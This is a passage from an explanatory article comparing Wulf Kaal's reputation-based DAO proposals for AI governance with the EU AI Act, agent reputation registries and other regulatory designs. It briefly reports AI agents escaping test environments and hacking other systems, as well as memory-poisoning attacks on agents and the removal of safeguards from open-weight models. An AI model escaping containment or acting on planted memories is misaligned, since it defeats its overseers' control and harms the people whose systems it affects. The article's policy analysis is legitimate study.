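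Calcaterra is more cautious about letting AI into a DAO. In the wiki discussion, he wrote that AI "ungoverned by human members" would violate the purpose of a group meant to promote human agency. He wanted people to direct any contribution an AI system made. He was willing to let members use pseudonyms but proposed that the DAO look for AI systems posing as people and take away their REP. Kung preferred a mix of identity-verified and unverified accounts, with each account getting more rights as its reputation grew.

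They differ on who should judge, which affects how much a good reputation means. If only people can vote, an agent's REP reflects human approval, but the reviewers may not keep up with the agents. Letting agents vote can make reviews fast and cheap, but similar agents may share blind spots and approve one another's mistakes.

Loss of REP also punishes only those who have some and want to keep it. A developer outside the DAO loses nothing when the DAO's members object to its model. The operator of an agent with a ruined reputation can open a new account and start from zero, which matters little unless customers insist on a long record. A DAO cannot fine a company or force it to withdraw a product unless the company has agreed to a contract that lets the DAO do so.

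### What exists so far

The wiki's pages on AI, mostly from 2023 and 2024, propose an AI Governance DAO whose members would use REP to vote on proposals for regulating future AI. Its developers would start by making free, open-source AI tools and earn REP through discussion and citations. They would charge for work only after the group had enough users and talent. Calcaterra admits that fees would then drive what the DAO stands for, which he calls both good and bad.

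The free stage, when the AI Governance DAO would form its culture and first rules, also has a problem. According to the DAO Governance Wiki, reputation with no money behind it is particularly easy to game, for example with fake accounts that cite one another's posts.

Its contributors also concede that decentralization has limits. They expect AI chip manufacturing to remain centralized for the foreseeable future, and they note that the energy needed for training may favor large organizations. They add that a lack of control can cause all the same problems as central control.

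The general framework is further along than the AI version. The DAO Governance Wiki links to a technical specification, a prototype, a demonstration and a long list of unfinished tasks. The wiki's *Talk:DAO Governance Framework* (2023) also lists a "former attempt" called CRDAO. When Calcaterra and Kung asked for $400,000 to develop the framework on the Cardano blockchain, voters rejected the request. The vote counted coins, the method they had criticized in their application, and only about 23% of the coins were cast in their favor.

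Other organizations have used reputation systems, including DEVxDAO, which Kaal helped to design. DAOstack was a platform for DAOs with reputation-based voting, though *The rise and fall of DAOstack* found that it mainly hosted small, short-lived DAOs. Neither had the task of overseeing AI.

Calcaterra described the AI Governance DAO as still "in brainstorming status". A list of the services it would sell has a heading but no entries. In July 2024 Kung wrote that people should test the framework many times on a small scale before expecting anyone to accept it.

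## Where critics and rival proposals disagree with Kaal

Few published responses address Kaal by name. In two law review exchanges, Kaal was responding to other scholars. Kaal (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles Via Dynamic Regulation*, commented on an article by the law professor Brett McDonnell, and three years later he answered Steven Schwarcz. Most objections to his ideas come from authors writing about AI law, adaptive regulation or blockchain in general. Where Kaal has not replied to an objection, his earlier work often suggests a possible reply.

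### Whether public law can keep up

Kaal argues that innovation is accelerating while federal and state agencies have become slower. The European Union's AI Act is a good test of this claim because its drafters expected the technology to change and still had to redesign part of the law before it passed.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by purpose, so software that screened job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, could be used for both. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, and the Act became law in 2024. Reuel and Undheim argue in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) that lawmakers could add these rules only because they were still negotiating the Act.

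The final Act gives officials four main ways to adjust it:

- Delegated acts let the Commission change specified parts of the law, such as the list of high-risk uses, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.
- Codes of practice, which companies and outside experts help to write, describe how developers of general-purpose models can comply.
- National authorities run regulatory sandboxes for AI and report on them every year.
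- The Commission reviews the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and most of the rest every four years.

Some critics understate this flexibility. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend this threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but Reuel and Undheim complain that the text has no provision for updating it. Article 7 lets the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removal does not lower overall protection, although Schrepel (2025) writes in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* that the Commission can only add uses.

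Schrepel's broader evidence is harder to dismiss. He scored eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 on fourteen criteria of adaptability. Under all eight, only the Commission can start a revision, and six soften the duty to review with phrases such as "where appropriate". The AI Act names technological breakthroughs as a ground for revision but says only that the Commission "may" act on them. Delegated acts cannot change the Act's definition of an AI system.

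He wants legislators to fix the basic principles and let technical thresholds change quickly. Regulators would receive data continuously, and national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could force a review once a preset threshold was crossed. The proposal is close to Kaal's dynamic regulation and supports his complaint about fixed rules, but it would operate entirely within public law, without a DAO.

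The Act has also been slow to take effect. The Commission could not inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale or fine their developers until August 2, 2026, more than five years after the first draft. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission may not be able to use its new powers on a problem that the drafters did not foresee.

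The United States moved much faster in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on July 1. A June executive order also called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

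A central authority can act within days if it already has a suitable power. Kaal could reply that dynamic regulation also requires regulators to learn from information and feedback. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Companies cannot easily prepare for a decision when they don't know the criteria, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything from it.

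*Governing Hyperobjects*, an essay in the same 2025 journal issue as Schrepel's, is more pessimistic about public law than Kaal is. It argues that AI, like global warming, is too large and dispersed for conventional regulation, and proposes decentralized rules that software enforces. Yet the essay concedes that officials can locate and regulate any particular AI system in production, as the Commerce Department did. Its argument therefore applies better to the combined effects of many systems than to a single dangerous model.

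*Move Fast and Break Things*, by Chesterman, also considers how fast the technology operates. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the stock market lost a trillion dollars in value and then recovered most of it, and automated trading was a suspected cause. Exchanges can pause trading, but Chesterman doubts that slowing everything down is sustainable, and he expects AI systems to help enforce the law. Even an agency that revised its rules every week would be too slow to supervise trades that take milliseconds. This is a reason to automate enforcement, as smart contracts do, but a public agency could still write the rules that the software enforces.

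### Investment data and adaptive rules as guides

Kaal's method uses investment data to identify technologies that may soon need rules. An obvious objection is that investors follow fashions. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey they have since updated, tracked 275 crypto tokens connected with AI agents. The tokens' combined value fell from $18.05 billion in April 2025 to $11.48 billion in September 2026, even as new tokens kept arriving.

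They also examined x402, a system AI agents can use to pay for services. One x402 payment contract on the Base blockchain had recorded 432,913 payments by September 2026, worth only $130,171 in total. Most of that amount arrived on a single day, when much of the same money passed repeatedly from one account to the next. A regulator who ranked technologies by market value would have seen a multibillion-dollar field, even though the measured payments showed almost no commerce.

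Kaal and Vermeulen used venture capital data, not token prices, and venture investors usually examine a company before they buy a share of it. Kaal could also say that a false alarm does little harm, since the agency loses only some time studying a technology that goes on to fail.

Missing a harmful technology is more serious, and some harms need almost no investment. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes how people can modify an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, on a single consumer graphics card. Someone who strips out a model's safeguards at home does not appear in any database of deals. Shen and colleagues found a similar gap in their own data. Of 1,420 agent projects, 441 had public code but no token, and developers were still working on 266 of these. Token prices would not have revealed any of them, though some may have raised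 venture capital.

Adaptive rules have drawbacks even when they are based on good information. A company that spends three years developing a medical product wants to know which rules will apply when the product is finished. Reuel and Undheim favor adaptive governance, but they list regulatory uncertainty among its risks, along with insufficient oversight and capture by industry.

Regulators could address the uncertainty by borrowing from contingent capital, whose trigger everyone knows in advance. They could announce that a stricter rule will apply once accidents pass a certain number. However, companies can use a published threshold to avoid the rule as well as to prepare for it. Reuel and Undheim predict that developers will train models to just under the AI Act's limit, or split one model into several products.

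Regulatory capture is a harder problem for Kaal. According to Reuel and Undheim, companies hold most of the expertise in generative AI, partly because universities cannot afford the necessary computing power. Regulators who frequently revise their rules must keep going back to those companies for advice, which gives the companies more chances to lobby. In Kaal's own history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an industry won exemptions after the public had lost interest.

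Kaal could reply that a debt conversion or an investment is better evidence than a lobbyist's testimony, because someone has put money behind it. He also wants his mechanisms only to supplement existing rules, which would stay in place if the signals proved misleading. Still, regulators would learn little from investments about the people a product might harm. Schrepel's proposal to let civil society groups trigger a review would give those people a way to influence regulation.

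### Reputation for AI agents

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that agents built on language models lack the stable identity that reputation needs. Human members of a DAO usually remember a penalty and cannot easily become someone else. A language-model agent, however, consists of a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of these while keeping the agent's name. A new instruction can change how the agent behaves. The operator can also erase its record of a past penalty, and can copy or replace the whole agent in seconds.

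They draw on a result from the theory of cooperation. People will keep helping strangers for the sake of their own reputation only if

q > c/b,

where q is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the person helped. If help costs $1 and is worth $4, people must know the other party's reputation in more than a quarter of their encounters. A public record should make q high. But if the record describes a model that the operator has since replaced, customers know the reputation of a name and not of the agent they are about to hire.

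Suppose an agent earns 500 REP by translating contracts accurately. Its operator then switches to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes. The agent keeps its 500 REP, and the votes and income that go with them, until reviewers notice the decline.

Kaal could answer that REP doesn't have to discipline the software. The operator receives the income and so has a reason to choose a good model and keep it working. Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators accountable works while someone can identify them. They expect this to become harder as agents hire other agents, and impossible for agents that have no owner. They also concede that large deposits could make fake identities uneconomical, though they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation. Kaal's communities already rely on stakes, so the distinction matters little for his purposes.

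However, deposits do not reveal whether an agent's model has changed. Hu and colleagues suggest tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration, so that any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. It is unclear how large a change must be to count. If every new memory counted, an agent that took notes after each job would never build a reputation.

Their case is mainly conceptual, with some support from experiments on the components of agents. In one experiment, attackers planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate. Such results show that an agent's behavior can change while its name stays the same. The experiments did not measure whether operators run better agents when the operators' income depends on a good record.

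Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) are more optimistic in *AgentReputation*. They propose keeping separate records for separate kinds of work, much as Kaal and Calcaterra propose separate kinds of REP, and also recording how strict each check was. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate in automated tests. Another has completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate under expert review. A customer who needs a security audit should prefer the second agent, although a single combined score would favor the first. Agents would also put up collateral and lose it for poor work. The design is untested, and Chishti and colleagues admit that they have not worked out how to prevent collusion between agents and reviewers or how newcomers would get started.

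The largest body of evidence on reputation for AI agents comes from ERC-8004, a standard for public agent registries that is not Kaal's design. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone except its owner or operators can leave feedback on it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the registries on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and looked for groups of accounts that behaved like one person using many names.

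| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback entry | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

At these prices, a thousand false reviews would cost about $55 on Ethereum and less than $3 on Base. *AgentValve* (2026) summarizes Xiong and colleagues as finding that more than 98% of the feedback included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so readers could not tell whether the reviewer had ever used the agent.

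Shen and colleagues counted 505,567 feedback entries from 21,872 addresses as of September 1, 2026. All the feedback on the Gnosis blockchain came from a single address. They write that "a few dozen addresses" control the supply of feedback, which fits some of the smaller registries but not their own total.

These figures are evidence against cheap, open reviews, which Kaal does not propose. Someone who posts a false review on ERC-8004 risks only a small transaction fee, whereas a voter in a validation pool risks REP. The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can also sell it with its record. Members cannot transfer REP, although an operator might still sell the password to an account. Shen and colleagues recommend making identities and reviews cost more, for example by requiring stakes, which is consistent with Kaal's approach.

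ERC-8004 also includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, which would be closer to a validation pool. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of this registry on the three blockchains they studied, so they had no data from the part of the standard that could have tested Kaal's idea most directly.

### Power and responsibility

Most of the evidence on power in DAOs concerns tokens that people can buy. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, examined ten major DAOs in 2022 and found that in several of them fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. Hu and Rong also cite low participation and the exclusion of people without tokens as well-documented problems.

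Kaal can fairly reply that findings on purchased tokens are weak evidence of whether REP would become equally concentrated. DAOstack's reputation-based DAOs were mostly too small and short-lived to show whether it would.

Low turnout could affect both systems, because members who have earned a vote may still lack time to study every proposal. If turnout fell below the minimum the DAO Governance Framework requires to change a rule, the rules would stay fixed, a problem Kaal criticizes in public law.

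Responsibility for harm is a more basic difficulty. Hu and Rong distinguish two ways decentralized AI can escape the law. A court may be unable to identify anyone responsible, or the responsible person may be unable to stop the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, an Ethereum service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A Dutch court sentenced one of its developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in 2024, but the program kept running.

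Law had some effect on Tornado Cash. Hu and Rong cite research finding that sanctions sharply reduced the money passing through it, because other businesses complied. They also note that members of a DAO can still decide collectively to intervene, which isn't possible with an agent that runs on sealed hardware and controls its own money. A reputation-based DAO could vote to stop using a harmful system, but it would be less able to compensate the victim, because the REP that members forfeit goes to other members.

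Hu and Rong agree with Kaal that software should enforce some of the rules, but they set ethical conditions: the rules must have legitimate authority behind them, people must be able to see and contest them, and nobody should hold arbitrary power over others. Kaal's communities might meet these conditions for their own members. But a person without REP who had been harmed by an approved AI system would have no vote on the rules or on the next approval.

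In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, Chaffer and co-authors use many of the same tools as Kaal but pay more attention to liability. Their blockchain registry would sort agents by risk and apply closer oversight to the riskier ones. Tokens that cannot be sold would record whether an agent complied with the rules, and a decentralized system would settle disputes. They also want special legal entities for AI agents, with limited liability and compulsory insurance. An injured person could then make a claim against the entity, and its insurer could pay. Governments would have to create those entities and enforce the insurance requirement, so the scheme relies on public law more than the word "decentralized" suggests.

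Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, starts with government registration. Developers of the most advanced models would have to register them before selling them in a country. They would tell the government, in confidence, how much data and computing power they had used, what safety tests they had run and what risks they knew of. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so they would help to enforce the rule. If a serious danger emerged, the government could suspend a model's registration and quickly halt its use. Hadfield also proposes registering and identifying autonomous agents.

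Compulsory disclosure would supply some of the inside knowledge that Kaal says central regulators lack. Hadfield's scheme also spreads enforcement among many buyers while leaving the final decision with an authority that courts and voters can hold to account. But the power to suspend a model would need limits, because an official could misuse it or yield to political pressure. Registration would also do little about someone who ran a modified open-weight model privately and sold nothing.

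Hadfield would also give private companies a role through what she calls regulatory markets. In earlier work with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, she described how governments could license private regulators, set the results they must achieve and require AI developers to buy their services. An expert community of the kind Kaal describes could in principle apply for a license. Developers of dangerous models would then have to pay for an inspection, and the government could withdraw the community's license if its members approved bad work.
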